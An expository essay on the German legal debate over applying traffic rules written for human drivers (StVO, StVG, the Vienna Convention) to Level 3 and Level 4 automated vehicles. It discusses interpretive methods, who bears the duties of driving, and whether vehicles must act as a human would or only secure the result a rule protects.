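# Applying traffic rules written for human drivers to automated vehicles: the interpretive problem and the German debate

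## The German traffic code and the vehicles it did not foresee

An automated vehicle has a system that performs the whole driving task for at least part of a journey. Germany allows these vehicles on public roads only if they can comply with the traffic rules. Most of those rules are in the national traffic code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO). Its drafters wrote it for human drivers, who look around, judge a situation and make themselves understood to others. Someone therefore has to work out what each provision requires of a machine, which is difficult even for ordinary rules.

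§ 4(1) of the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, forbids a driver with traffic behind to brake hard without a compelling reason. A learner driver understands this at once, but a programmer can't copy it directly into software, because the regulation doesn't specify the deceleration at which braking becomes hard or list the reasons that count as compelling. In April 2021 a driver braked to a standstill because of a fox, and the car behind ran into hers. A Bavarian local court, the AG Pfaffenhofen, held in *Verkehrsunfall nach Vollbremsung zum Schutz eines Fuchses* (2022) that the fox was not a compelling reason. A child in the same spot presumably would have been. An automated vehicle would therefore have to recognise what is in front of it and weigh the need to protect it against the danger to the people behind, but the regulation doesn't say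 how to weigh them.

Other provisions depend more explicitly on a human driver. § 3(1) requires drivers to adapt their speed to factors including their "personal abilities". Under § 11(3), a driver may rely on another road user to give way only after the two have reached an understanding. The code also contains numerical rules, such as the 50 km/h limit in built-up areas and the 1.5 metres that a car must leave when overtaking a cyclist in town.

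### Where the rules come from

The rules for driving and the rules for building vehicles have different origins. The driving rules are based on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, whose parties (84 in 2020) must keep their national traffic rules in line with it. In *Völker- und europarechtliche Vorgaben für das automatisierte Fahren* (2020), the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, traced Articles 8 and 13 of the treaty to the idea that every vehicle has a human driver who can control it at all times. An amendment that took effect for Germany in March 2016 allowed more automated driving. The research service thought in 2020 that vehicles with no driver would need another revision, and one followed in July 2022. The new Article 34bis treats the requirement of a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system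 that complies with the applicable technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation.

Vehicle approval rests on a separate treaty, the 1958 Agreement. By 2020 the UN Economic Commission for Europe maintained 152 technical regulations under it, on subjects such as brakes, headlights and steering. Each party chooses which ones to accept. The EU joined by a 1997 decision, and its accession binds Germany without any further German statute. The EU also has its own type-approval system, in which a national authority certifies a model and the certificate is valid across the Union. In Germany that authority is the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the Federal Motor Transport Authority. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has governed this system since September 2020 and applies directly in every member state. Once a model is approved, a local authority still has to register each car.

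The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), Germany's Road Traffic Act (StVG), is a statute passed by parliament. The StVO is an ordinance that the executive issues under the authority of the StVG, so the StVG prevails if the two conflict. Both rank below the constitution and give way to directly applicable EU law.

German lawyers distinguish behaviour law, the rules on how to act in traffic, from approval law, the rules on which vehicles may take part in it. For an ordinary car the two hardly overlap. The KBA is concerned with whether the brakes work, and the driver decides whether to use them for a fox, though a court may later review her decision. For an automated vehicle they do overlap, because the StVG requires the vehicle's equipment to be able to comply with the traffic rules that apply to drivers. Behaviour law therefore becomes part of the technical specification, and before the first vehicle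 leaves the factory someone must decide what counts as a compelling reason to brake, a question that a court would otherwise settle after an accident.

### Two levels of automation and two statutes

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a normally capable driver could manage). *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), describes them. At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes for a while, but the driver watches the whole time. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching, and the system calls the driver back when it reaches a limit, usually with a few seconds' notice. A Level 4 system detects all its own limits and can always bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside. It can therefore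 run with nobody at the wheel, but only in the conditions its makers designed it for. The Karlsruhe engineer Christoph Stiller told Knauth (*Autofahren der Zukunft*, 2026) that almost all manufacturers combine cameras, radar and laser sensors from Level 3 upwards.

The StVG's terms for automation do not match SAE's. The StVG uses "highly or fully automated" (*hoch- oder vollautomatisiert*) only for Level 3 vehicles and calls Level 4 vehicles "autonomous", whereas SAE calls Level 4 "High Driving Automation". In a bill of January 2026, the federal government proposed replacing "highly or fully automated" with "automated".

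Level 3 automation allows drivers to attend to something else, which was impermissible or at least problematic in Germany before the legal changes of 2016 and 2017, according to a 2018 paper from the Bundestag. Parliament settled the matter with §§ 1a and 1b StVG, in force since 21 June 2017. Whoever switches the system on remains the driver in law, even with hands off the wheel. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when it is obvious that the conditions for its use no longer hold. The system must let the driver override it at any moment and must signal in good time that a human has to take over. The permission to turn away does not extend to cars with only driver assistance, where looking away can still count as negligence, according to an evaluation of the 2017 statute published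 by the Bundestag.

The 2021 statute allowed vehicles to operate without a driver. EU approval law always presupposed one, as the Bundesregierung argued in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), and the federal government did not want to wait for the EU to act. Under §§ 1d to 1l StVG, an autonomous vehicle may operate if its equipment meets a list of technical requirements, the KBA has issued an operating permit, the competent authority has approved the operating area, and the vehicle has an ordinary registration. The operating area is a defined part of the public road network, so approval for one town does not extend to the next. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, sets out the details. Parliament last amended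 this ordinance in May 2026. EU approval is now available for Level 4 vehicles, but so far only for small series of up to 1,500.

The vehicle still needs a human technical supervisor, who must be able to deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres for it, for instance when it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The supervisor does not have to watch every journey. If the vehicle cannot continue properly, it must put itself into the minimal risk condition, which means stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The government regulated remote driving, in which a person steers the vehicle from elsewhere, in a separate ordinance in 2025.

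Few of the vehicles these statutes permit are on the road. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have given up Level 3 for the time being, Autohaus reported in November in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* (2026). Level 4 services run mostly as trials and pilots, according to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* by the lawyer Kizilirmak (2026). The American robotaxi company Waymo announced in September that it would begin test drives in Munich, and it aims to open a commercial service there towards the end of 2027.

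### How German lawyers read a provision

The StVO has no separate rules for machines, so applying it to automated vehicles depends on how one reads the existing rules. German lawyers have a settled method for this, summarised in *Einzelfragen zur Regulierung des autonomen Fahrens* (2021) by the Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. They begin with a provision's wording, then consider its place within the statute and the legal order as a whole. They also examine its history, chiefly the drafts and the official reasons for them, to find out what the lawmaker wanted, and they ask what purpose the provision serves. These approaches apply side by side. If several readings remain possible but only one agrees with the constitution, lawyers must choose that one.

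Reading a rule in the context of the statute can clarify a good deal, even when the rule is short. § 3(2) StVO forbids drivers to obstruct the flow of traffic by going too slowly without a "good" reason (*triftig*), whereas § 4(1) requires a "compelling" one (*zwingend*) for hard braking. The different wording in neighbouring sections suggests different thresholds, with the one for braking presumably higher.

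The definition of the minimal risk condition shows how legislative history can bear on interpretation. The government's bill referred to the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. Parliament enacted a version, § 1d(4), that lists the vehicle's occupants first. A lawyer deciding whether a vehicle may stop somewhere safe for everyone except its passengers would treat that change as relevant.

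A rule's purpose matters most in practice when a case involves something the lawmaker did not or could not consider, and the research service gives new technology as its example. Most of the StVO was written without considering automated vehicles. Lawyers disagree, however, about what "purpose" means. Some mean the aims the historical lawmaker actually had, while others mean an objective purpose of the law, independent of what its makers had in mind. The two usually give the same answer for a fox on the road. Their answers can differ for a vehicle without a driver, because the StVO's drafters had aims for human drivers and apparently none for software.

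"Compelling reason" is an undefined legal term (*unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff*), a deliberately open expression that courts interpret case by case. In the fox judgment, the court rejected a claim for €3,034.59, the third of the claimant's loss that the other side's insurer had declined to pay. It reasoned that the rule exists to prevent rear-end collisions and the resulting injuries and damage, so hard braking is justified only to protect something at least as valuable. The court considered a motor vehicle more valuable than a small animal. Drivers may spare an animal that poses no danger to them or their car only if they can do so without impairing road safety, and by the claimant's own account, this fox had never stepped onto the road.

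The claimant refused to advance the cost of an accident analyst, and the court found hard braking proven based on the accounts of those involved and the witnesses. Its reasoning gives no deceleration figure, so an engineer can take from the case a way of weighing the considerations, but not a threshold. The judgment does not bind other courts, and its logic would probably lead to a different result for a wild boar, which can wreck a car.

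Courts sometimes set numbers where the code does not. § 4(1) requires a following distance that is normally large enough to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but the code gives no figure apart from a 50-metre minimum for heavier lorries and buses on motorways. Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal reference text, lists figures used in practice. One rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading, in metres. Some higher regional courts have required at least the distance a vehicle covers in 1.5 seconds on a fast road, and a gap of less than 0.8 seconds counts as dangerous. At 100 km/h these come to 50, about 42 and about 22 metres. A programmer can use all three, but would still have to decide which one the vehicle should keep to and when the word "normally" permits a shorter distance.

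Legislators choose open terms because nobody can list everything that might run, roll or fall in front of a car, and a fixed list would be out of date as soon as something new turned up. An open term lets a court reach a sensible result in a case that no drafter imagined, and its meaning can shift with circumstances without an amendment. The drawback is that road users find out only afterwards whether their reason was good enough. People accept this fairly easily because hardly anyone has to state in advance what they would brake for. A manufacturer, however, must in effect make that decision in advance, and its choice governs every vehicle that runs the same software.

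The person who has to make that choice faces several easily confused questions about the single sentence on hard braking. Does it bind a vehicle that nobody is driving, and if so, through whom? Must the vehicle brake as a careful human would, or only avoid causing needless rear-end collisions? Can a machine detect the facts that determine the answer? May it break the rule when following it would be more dangerous? And who is responsible if the vehicle stops for the fox after all? Answering one question does not settle the others. For example, the rule can be binding even if the vehicle is technically unable to follow it, and a vehicle that follows it exactly may still be wrong to do so in a particular situation. Whether the rule binds at all must be answered first, because if it does not, there is nothing to interpret.

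## Establishing whether the rules bind an automated vehicle, and through whom

The rule on hard braking binds "whoever drives ahead" (*wer vorausfährt*), and most duties in the StVO likewise bind a person who drives or otherwise takes part in traffic. Some provisions name the vehicle instead. Under § 2(1) vehicles must use the carriageway, and under § 11(2) vehicles crawling in a motorway jam must leave a gap between the lanes for police and rescue services. But only people and legal persons such as companies can owe a duty in German law, so "vehicles must" means that their drivers must.

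This wording does not work without a driver. A driverless car that brakes hard for a fox may be driving ahead of someone, but there is no "whoever" to have broken the rule. The StVG allows a vehicle to be used in automated mode only if it is able to comply with the traffic rules, and it places duties on the people who build, keep, supervise or use the vehicle. It does not treat the car as a person, so a car that cannot comply has not itself breached a rule, but nobody may operate it in that mode.

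German law has worked like this only since 2017. Before then the main obstacle was the human driver's own duties.

### The driver who was not allowed to look away

A project group at the Federal Highway Research Institute (Bundesanstalt für Straßenwesen) set out the older view. In *Rechtsfolgen zunehmender Fahrzeugautomatisierung*, Gasser, Arzt and colleagues (2012) distinguished three degrees of automation beyond ordinary driver assistance, which they called partial, high and full. They judged the lawfulness of each by whether the driver's attention stays on the traffic and whether she can take control at any moment. They considered partial automation lawful because the driver monitors the system constantly, but not high or full automation, because a driver who relied completely on such a system would breach her own duties under the traffic code. The group was unsure even about drivers who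 take their hands off the wheel but keep watching, and wanted psychologists to find out whether this impairs the constant caution that § 1(1) StVO demands.

On this argument, the user would have breached the code even if the car had driven faultlessly. By 2010 the Technical University of Braunschweig had a research car, Leonie, that drove round the city's ring road without any intervention, but with a safety driver ready to step in at any time. On the group's reasoning, those trips presumably complied with the code because the safety driver was paying attention. Borges, in *Automatisierte Fahrzeuge im Straßenverkehr*, thinks the 2012 study probably had a great influence in practice.

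The driver's duty also had a basis in the Vienna Convention, which requires a driver in Article 8(1) and constant control by that driver in Article 8(5). The treaty binds only states, so a developer cannot breach Article 8, but Germany could hardly relax the driver's duty of control while the article remained unchanged.

Borges recounts that in March 2014 a UN working party accepted an amendment proposed by Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria. Under the new paragraph 5bis, in force since 2016, a system that influences how a vehicle drives counts as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the international technical regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The amendment did not change the first paragraph, which still required every vehicle to have a driver.

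The German statute of 2017 fits this pattern. § 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic, but under § 1a(4) she remains the driver. The StVO did not need rewording, because the StVG prevails over it. A driver who relies on the system within the limits of § 1b no longer breaches a duty, so the central objection of 2012 no longer holds for Level 3.

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic did not allow for vehicles without a driver until Article 34bis took effect in 2022. Under that article, an automated driving system that meets a state's technical and operating rules satisfies the requirement of a driver, but only within that state. This is a legal fiction, since the article neither makes the system a driver nor assigns the driver's duties to anyone else. Germany had passed its own law on driverless operation in the summer of 2021, when the treaty still required a driver. The tension probably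 mattered little in practice, since the detailed German ordinance also dates from 2022.

### Compliance as a property of the vehicle

For Level 3, the central provision is § 1a(2) no. 2 StVG, which requires that the vehicle's equipment be able, during automated driving, to comply with the traffic rules directed at driving (*den an die Fahrzeugführung gerichteten Verkehrsvorschriften zu entsprechen*). The official evaluation of the 2017 statute, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, repeats this wording but mistakenly cites it as no. 4. It describes the requirement as a consequence of how the law defines these driving functions.

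The German federal government's 2021 bill set a parallel requirement for autonomous vehicles in § 1e(2) no. 2, adding that the equipment must comply with the rules "independently". The same provision requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If harm to one protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk either way, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics.

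The evaluation applies the 2017 clause to "Level 3 and Level 4", whereas the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages confine it to SAE Level 3. The difference may come from an older German scale. The official reasons for the 2017 statute used a ministry round table's classification, which ran only from 0 to 4, so "Level 4" in a German document of that period does not necessarily mean SAE Level 4. The new label that the government proposed in 2026 would remove some of the confusion, but it would not by itself change what the equipment must be able to do.

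Four expressions in the clause determine what the vehicle must be able to do, and the usual methods of interpretation make the meaning of some of them fairly clear.

"Able to" describes a capability, so one violation doesn't prove that the equipment lacks it, just as one missed stop sign doesn't prove that a person can't drive. But the context suggests a stricter standard. A Level 3 system must also recognise when a human has to drive and call the driver back in good time. Under the 2021 bill, an autonomous vehicle must put itself into the minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking traffic law. Both requirements imply that the equipment must comply for as long as it is driving and stop driving when it no longer can. The purpose of the clause also supports a stricter standard, since a driver who may look away cannot be relied on to correct mistakes. The statute gives no error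 rate, however, so a developer cannot tell from it how many violations per thousand kilometres are compatible with being "able".

The clause does not list the "traffic rules" it means. In ordinary usage the expression covers the StVO and the signs that authorities put up under it, and probably also rules of conduct in other statutes. It is unlikely to cover technical standards for brakes or headlights, because § 1a(3) deals with approval separately. The clause also does not say whether the equipment must comply with the rules in force when the vehicle is supplied or when it is driven. § 1a sets conditions for operating a vehicle and not just for selling it, so the rules in force on the day of the journey presumably apply. If the StVO changes, a car that met the requirement before might then need a software update to keep meeting it. However, the manufacturer declares compliance when it supplies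 the vehicle, and it can't do so for rules that don't exist yet. On balance the wording favours the rules in force at the time of the journey, but it does not make clear who has to provide the update.

The most useful word in the clause is *Fahrzeugführung*, in the phrase "directed at driving", which means the activity of driving, whereas *Fahrzeugführer* means the driver. A rule can apply to driving even if no person is doing it, which avoids the problem of the missing "whoever" in the StVO. Under the 2021 bill, the vehicle's keeper must make arrangements for compliance with "the other" traffic rules, those not directed at driving. Together the two provisions seem to cover every traffic rule, assigning each either to the vehicle's equipment or to the keeper's organisation.

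The last expression is "comply". *Entsprechen* means to correspond to something or satisfy it, which a thing can do without understanding the rule, whereas it would be odd to say the same of *befolgen*, to obey. The 2021 bill uses *einhalten*, to observe, for the same requirement, so the government apparently saw no difference of substance. The Bundesrat, the chamber in which the German states take part in federal legislation, commented on the bill, and the government passed its comments on to parliament in April 2021. The Bundesrat noted that the bill left the StVO's rules of conduct untouched, and concluded that all road users may rely on autonomous vehicles to keep to them. On that view, others can see from outside the vehicle whether it complies. The verb does not settle whether the vehicle must act as a human driver would or only achieve the result that the rule protects.

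### All the rules, or only some of them

Manufacturers state the limits of a Level 3 system in a system description, which raises the question of whether they may list a traffic rule among those limits. Steege's Stuttgart doctoral thesis on whether existing traffic rules are adequate for automated driving, *Automatisierte Rechtsanwendung und ihre Grenzen* (2022), distinguishes two readings of § 1a(2) no. 2. The narrow reading requires the system to comply with certain traffic rules in a situation, while the wide reading requires it to comply with all of them.

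For many rules the choice makes no difference. Motorways have no zebra crossings, so neither reading requires a system that works only on motorways to give way to pedestrians there. The choice does matter for the emergency corridor, the gap that drivers must leave for rescue vehicles. This duty arises when motorway traffic slows to walking pace, which is where a traffic-jam system would be most useful. A manufacturer might build such a system to stay in the middle of its lane, and state in the system description that it does not form a corridor and that the driver must do so.

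On the narrow reading this may be lawful, because the system complies with the rules the manufacturer has assigned to it and the driver handles the rest. The statute offers some support for this reading. § 1a(1) permits automated driving only where the driver uses the function as intended, and the manufacturer largely defines the intended use. The equipment must also warn the driver about any use that contradicts the system description. Level 3 also presupposes a human who steps in when the conditions for using the system obviously no longer hold, and most drivers would notice a siren directly behind the car even while reading email.

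The wording supports the wide reading, since the clause refers to the traffic rules directed at driving without limiting them to some of those rules. The wide reading also fits better with § 1b. If the driver has to form the corridor herself, she has to notice that the traffic is slowing down, so she can't really turn away from it. The declared limit would in effect withdraw the permission the statute gives her to do so.

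The narrow reading also faces a technical objection. The system has to recognise when a human must take over, but if it cannot detect the circumstances in which a rule applies, it cannot detect that it has reached its limit. For example, a system that doesn't recognise a police officer's hand signals will not call the driver back when an officer is signalling. Describing this gap in the system description informs the driver, but the system will still fail to request a takeover.

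The strongest objection to the narrow reading is probably constitutional. Parliament and the executive decide which traffic rules apply on German roads. If a manufacturer could exempt its car from a rule by mentioning the rule in a document, a private company would be making part of that decision, and two cars in the same traffic jam could be subject to different rules.

Under the wide reading, a manufacturer may still limit the situations in which the system drives, for example to motorways, daytime or speeds up to a certain limit. Within those situations the system has to comply with every rule that applies to driving. This leaves two lawful designs for the traffic jam. The car can form the emergency corridor itself, or it can detect in good time that traffic is slowing towards walking pace and hand over to the driver before the duty arises. The second design is easier to build, but it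 removes much of the appeal of a traffic-jam system.

The manufacturer must also make a binding declaration in the system description that the vehicle meets the statutory requirements. On the wide reading, a sentence in the same document excluding the emergency corridor would contradict that declaration. Designers of a Level 3 system therefore take a considerable risk if they rely on the narrow reading, even though the statute does not expressly rule that reading out.

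The narrow reading is much less useful for autonomous vehicles. Nobody on board has to take over, and under the 2021 bill the equipment must manage the driving task in its operating area without a driver intervening. When it reaches the limits of that area or of its technology, it has to stop safely and can't rely on a passenger to follow the rule.

### The people behind the machine

A vehicle cannot owe a duty, so someone else must. At Level 3 the obvious candidate is the person who switched the system on, because § 1a(4) treats her as the driver. She therefore remains the person the rule calls "whoever drives ahead", even when the system brakes for a fox.

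This keeps the StVO formally intact, but it means a rule can be broken without the driver being at fault. Suppose the car brakes hard without a compelling reason while its driver is reading, which § 1b allows her to do. This violates § 4(1), and the only person who fits the provision's wording is the driver, who did nothing wrong. While the car is driving itself, she has different duties, chiefly to take over without delay when necessary. According to the evaluation published by the Deutscher Bundestag, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation. Whether she hesitated culpably depends on the individual case. Once she takes the wheel, the StVO's rules on braking, distance and speed bind her fully again.

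An autonomous vehicle has no driver. The 2021 bill defines it as one that can perform the driving task "without a person driving", so a passenger who sets its destination does not become its driver. The bill divides the remaining duties among the keeper, the technical supervisor and the manufacturer.

The keeper (*Halter*) is roughly whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it. For a robotaxi, this would usually be the operating company. Under the bill, the keeper has to maintain the vehicle's systems, arrange for compliance with the rules that do not concern driving, and perform the tasks of technical supervision. The Bundesregierung assumed that private individuals would not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future. It expected the routine work to fall mainly on commercial keepers, whose costs it estimated at about €10.5 million a year, compared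 with roughly €300,000 for manufacturers. These duties concern maintenance and organisation, and do not make the keeper responsible under the StVO for an individual lane change. The keeper usually has no influence on how the software drives.

The technical supervisor comes closer to driving. The official reasons for the bill, as the Bundesrat quoted them, class her two main tasks, approving manoeuvres and deactivating the vehicle, as duties that concern driving. If a crashed car blocks the lane and the vehicle proposes to pass it on the oncoming side, she decides whether to allow it. But she normally learns of a problem only when the vehicle reports one, so a rule about braking distance can hardly be addressed to her if she wasn't watching and had no reason to.

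The supervisor may also be hard to identify. The Bundesrat expected keepers to hire service companies with several employees, so an injured person would not know who was on duty at the time of the accident. In its comments, it therefore asked that keepers record the supervisor's name.

The remaining candidate is the manufacturer. It does not take part in traffic and is not an addressee of the StVO, but it is the only candidate that can determine how the vehicle will brake. The law regulates it through vehicle approval. Under the bill, the manufacturer must make a binding declaration, both to the KBA and in the operating manual, that the vehicle meets the requirements of § 1e(2), including the ability to comply with traffic rules. It must also carry out a risk assessment and offer training to those involved in operating the vehicle.

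Under international approval law, too, developers must demonstrate compliance with local traffic rules, as Lukas Westhofen and four colleagues at the German Aerospace Center point out, citing UN regulations, in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). They see a central difficulty, which they call the congruence problem, in making the system's interpretation of a rule mean the same as the legal one. The problem arises because the manufacturer has to settle on a reading of rules that are not addressed to it, and a court may later read them differently.

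Dividing the duties in this way works only if each person can do what the law requires of them. The Bundesrat doubted that this was so for data storage under the 2021 bill, because the keeper had to store certain driving data but no provision obliged the manufacturer to build a vehicle that could store them. The bill avoids this problem for the traffic rules by requiring the company that designs the vehicle to show that the vehicle can comply with them.

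In law, a driver's duties cannot pass to the vehicle when she leaves the driving seat as an estate passes to an heir, because an heir is a person whom creditors can sue and a vehicle is not. An heir also takes over the whole estate, whereas several of the driver's duties are meaningless for a machine and others require hands. The comparison is still useful to engineers as a working method, since they can go through the driver's duties one by one and ask what the software has to take over.

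### Which duties the machine takes over

The duties that carry over most easily to automated vehicles concern how the vehicle moves and what it signals. Speed, distance, lane choice, priority, indicating and braking are part of driving under § 1a(2) no. 2 and § 1e(2) no. 2. This holds whether the StVO addresses the duties to "whoever drives", to "vehicles" or to nobody in particular.

§ 24a StVG forbids driving with 0.5 per mille of alcohol or more in the blood, a rule that cannot apply to software. At Level 3 the ban still binds the user, who remains the driver and may have to take over within seconds. In an autonomous vehicle it binds no one, so a passenger may ride home drunk. The ban's purpose is to ensure that drivers are fit to drive, and the 2021 bill pursues the same purpose by requiring the equipment to recognise its own limits and report any impairment of its functions to the technical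 supervisor without delay. It is less clear whether the supervisor must be sober. The alcohol limit applies to people who drive, and its wording doesn't seem to cover someone who approves manoeuvres from a control room, though an employer would presumably require sobriety anyway.

Haufe's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, § 23 Sonstige Pflichten von Fahrzeugführenden* reproduces two equipment rules that show how a driver's personal duty can become a design requirement. Anyone driving a vehicle of more than 3.5 tonnes must make sure that its prescribed emergency braking assistant is switched on above 30 km/h, with exceptions for certain work vehicles. A driverless lorry has no driver to check this during the journey, so the manufacturer has to build it so that the assistant is on. The code also bans devices that display or disrupt speed checks, and if a device has other uses as well, the driver may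 not use the speed-check function. If a driverless car's map data include speed camera locations, someone has to decide whether the vehicle is "using" that function, and the safest course is to leave the data out.

Other provisions combine duties the vehicle can perform with duties that need a person. When a vehicle breaks down where others might not see it in time, § 15 StVO requires hazard lights at once and then a warning triangle, placed about 100 metres behind the vehicle on a fast road. An automated vehicle can switch on the lights, and the 2021 bill expressly requires it to do so when it stops at a system limit, but it cannot put out the triangle. The bill obliges the technical supervisor to contact the passengers immediately and take the measures necessary for traffic safety, which might mean sending someone out with a triangle, though probably not in time to be of much use. Similarly,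 after an accident the car can stop, but people have to help the injured and exchange details.

The rules on seat belts and loads largely concern tasks other than driving. Passengers have to wear seat belts whoever or whatever is driving. The people who load a vehicle have to secure the load, and the keeper of a driverless lorry has to arrange for this.

Police instructions are more contentious. § 36 StVO requires road users to follow an officer's signs and directions, and § 38 requires them to clear the way at once for a vehicle with blue lights and siren. Both tell a driver where to go or when to stop, so they are plausibly rules directed at driving, which the equipment must be able to follow. The Bundesrat nevertheless wanted an express requirement in § 1e(2) no. 2. It argued that rescue services depend on other vehicles making room, sometimes with lives at stake, and that manufacturers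 therefore have to program driverless cars to clear the road immediately. It described the addition as a clarification, which implies that the duty would exist without it. A manufacturer that thought its vehicles could ignore sirens because the bill did not expressly forbid it would be relying on the narrow reading where it is hardest to defend.

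## Choosing between human-like driving and the result a rule protects

A driver who reverses must rule out any danger to others and, if necessary, have someone outside give directions (§ 9(5) StVO). A driverless delivery van has nobody to follow such directions, and its sensors may cover the space behind it better than a helper on the pavement. Such a van might back out of a yard without a helper and endanger no one. It has complied if § 9(5) requires only that reversing not endanger anyone, but it has omitted a required step if the rule prescribes what a driver has to do.

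Steege distinguishes two ways of understanding traffic law. In the action-oriented (*handlungsorientiert*) understanding, a rule prescribes the conduct expected of a human driver, and the vehicle must do the same. In the outcome-oriented (*erfolgsorientiert*) understanding, the rule prescribes a result, which a machine may reach in its own way. *Erfolg* ordinarily means success, but in German legal usage it means any result, including a bad one such as a death.

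Whether norms meant for human driving suit machines at all is disputed. On this question, *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) refers to Steege, one of its co-authors, and to a 2021 article by Gstöttner, Jessen, Lachmayer and Uhlmann on whether automated vehicles may break the law. Steege concludes in his thesis that existing laws need adapting, which suggests he does not expect interpretation alone to solve the problem.

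Under many provisions, both readings lead to the same behavior. For instance, a vehicle that stops at a red light does what a human driver would do and also secures the result the rule protects. The readings differ where the code describes something a person does with their body or attention. § 3(2a), for example, requires drivers near children, elderly people and people who need help to slow down and be ready to brake, to avoid endangering them. A human driver gets ready by holding a foot over the brake pedal, while software that can brake at any moment is always ready. On an outcome-oriented reading, the only remaining question is whether the vehicle is going slowly enough to keep those people safe.

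The StVG leaves the choice open, since a vehicle can "comply" with a rule in either way. In a conference talk on what an autonomous vehicle has to be able to do, Sesing (2021) associated the 2017 statute with conformity to norms (*Normkonformität*) and the 2021 statute with sensitivity to norms (*Normsensitivität*). A bystander can check conformity by watching the vehicle, which suits an outcome-oriented reading. Sensitivity suggests a vehicle that recognises the rule as a rule. The 2021 statute presupposes this to some extent, because a vehicle can hardly ask its technical supervisor to approve a manoeuvre that breaks a rule unless it recognises that the manoeuvre would do so. But a vehicle that recognises a rule could still satisfy it without driving as a human would.

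### The case for applying the rules unchanged

One argument for holding automated vehicles to the same conduct as people is equal treatment. Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road for Automated Driving Systems*, compare approval of an automated system to a driving licence. A licence proves that a person knows a region's traffic rules and can follow them, and they argue that an automated system likewise needs certification against well-defined rules of the road. Motorists who have paid a traffic fine would probably find this fair and object if a robotaxi could skip certification because it has better sensors.

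However, the code already sets different requirements for different drivers. § 3(1) ties speed to "personal abilities", so a driver with slow reactions may have to take a bend more slowly than one with quick reactions. The constitutional principle of equality also permits different treatment for a factual reason, and a large difference in reaction time is presumably such a reason. The comparison with a licence is also inconclusive, because an examiner can assess either a candidate's movements or the results of their driving.

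Equal treatment can also benefit the industry. The German ordinance on autonomous vehicles required a vehicle to be removed from the road immediately if its minimal risk condition endangered traffic. In February 2026, before the latest amendment of the ordinance, the digital industry association Bitkom asked for a workable interpretation of this duty, in line with the existing rules for conventional vehicles (Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026)). Treating the autonomous vehicle like an ordinary broken-down car would have relaxed the duty.

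The argument from predictability is harder to answer. For a long time, most road users around an automated vehicle will be people, and they will expect it to behave as a human driver would. Salem and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing, where the passengers might want the vehicle to stop only if a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian expects it to slow down early. A vehicle with good brakes could approach at 50 km/h, brake at the last moment and stop before the crossing every time. It would never hit anyone, but the pedestrian can't know that and would probably jump back or not step out at all.

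Under § 26(1) of the code, drivers may approach a crossing only at moderate speed when somebody recognisably wants to use it. Under § 8(2), a driver who has to give way must show in good time, through the way they drive, that they will do so, especially by keeping to a moderate speed. These rules protect people's ability to rely on the approaching vehicle as well as their physical safety. An outcome-oriented reader who describes the protected result completely will therefore also require the vehicle to slow down early, much as a careful driver would.

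Predictability does not always favour the letter of the law, though, because people also predict what drivers usually do. Stampf, Knuth and colleagues (2024) observe in *Law and Order* that minor traffic violations are common and partly accepted in society, whereas automated vehicles will have to keep to the letter of the law. In a virtual-reality simulation with 30 participants in Germany, they compared several ways for the vehicle to respond when a passenger's wishes conflicted with a legal limit. All of them produced more conflict than manual driving, and the choice between them affected neither perceived conflict nor trust. Users might override the vehicle to get their way. The sample was small and consisted of people inside the vehicle, so the study provides little evidence about pedestrians or the driver behind. But it does show that "human-like" is ambiguous, because the action-oriented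 reading refers to the conduct the law expects of drivers, and many drivers do not meet that expectation.

In 2017 and again in 2021, parliament tied automated driving to the existing traffic rules when it could have written separate ones for machines. The argument from this decision is that a developer who reads a rule more loosely for a machine than for a driver seems to be reopening a question parliament has settled.

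But parliament's decision about which rules apply does not mean that a vehicle must follow them by moving as a human driver would. The advisory firm Rödl & Partner thought that automated systems still fit poorly into the StVG after the 2017 statute, because the act's framework, including the roles of keeper and driver, was not yet adapted to them (*Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*). If that is right, the StVO's silence is weak evidence of a deliberate choice between the readings.

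The last argument is that an outcome-oriented reading leaves the company to make choices that the legislature normally makes for drivers. The company must name the result that § 9(5) protects, decide how reliably the van must achieve it and choose what counts as evidence. Steege discusses the manufacturer as a "substitute legislator" (*Ersatzgesetzgeber*) in connection with its power to define the intended use of a Level 3 system, and the same concern arises here.

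The action-oriented reading reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because "what a driver would have to do" is often just as open to interpretation. Developers have to decide whether they may assume that an adult at the kerb will wait for the vehicle to pass, and whether they may assume the same of a child. According to Salem and colleagues, developers cannot specify behaviour without such assumptions and can at best write them down.

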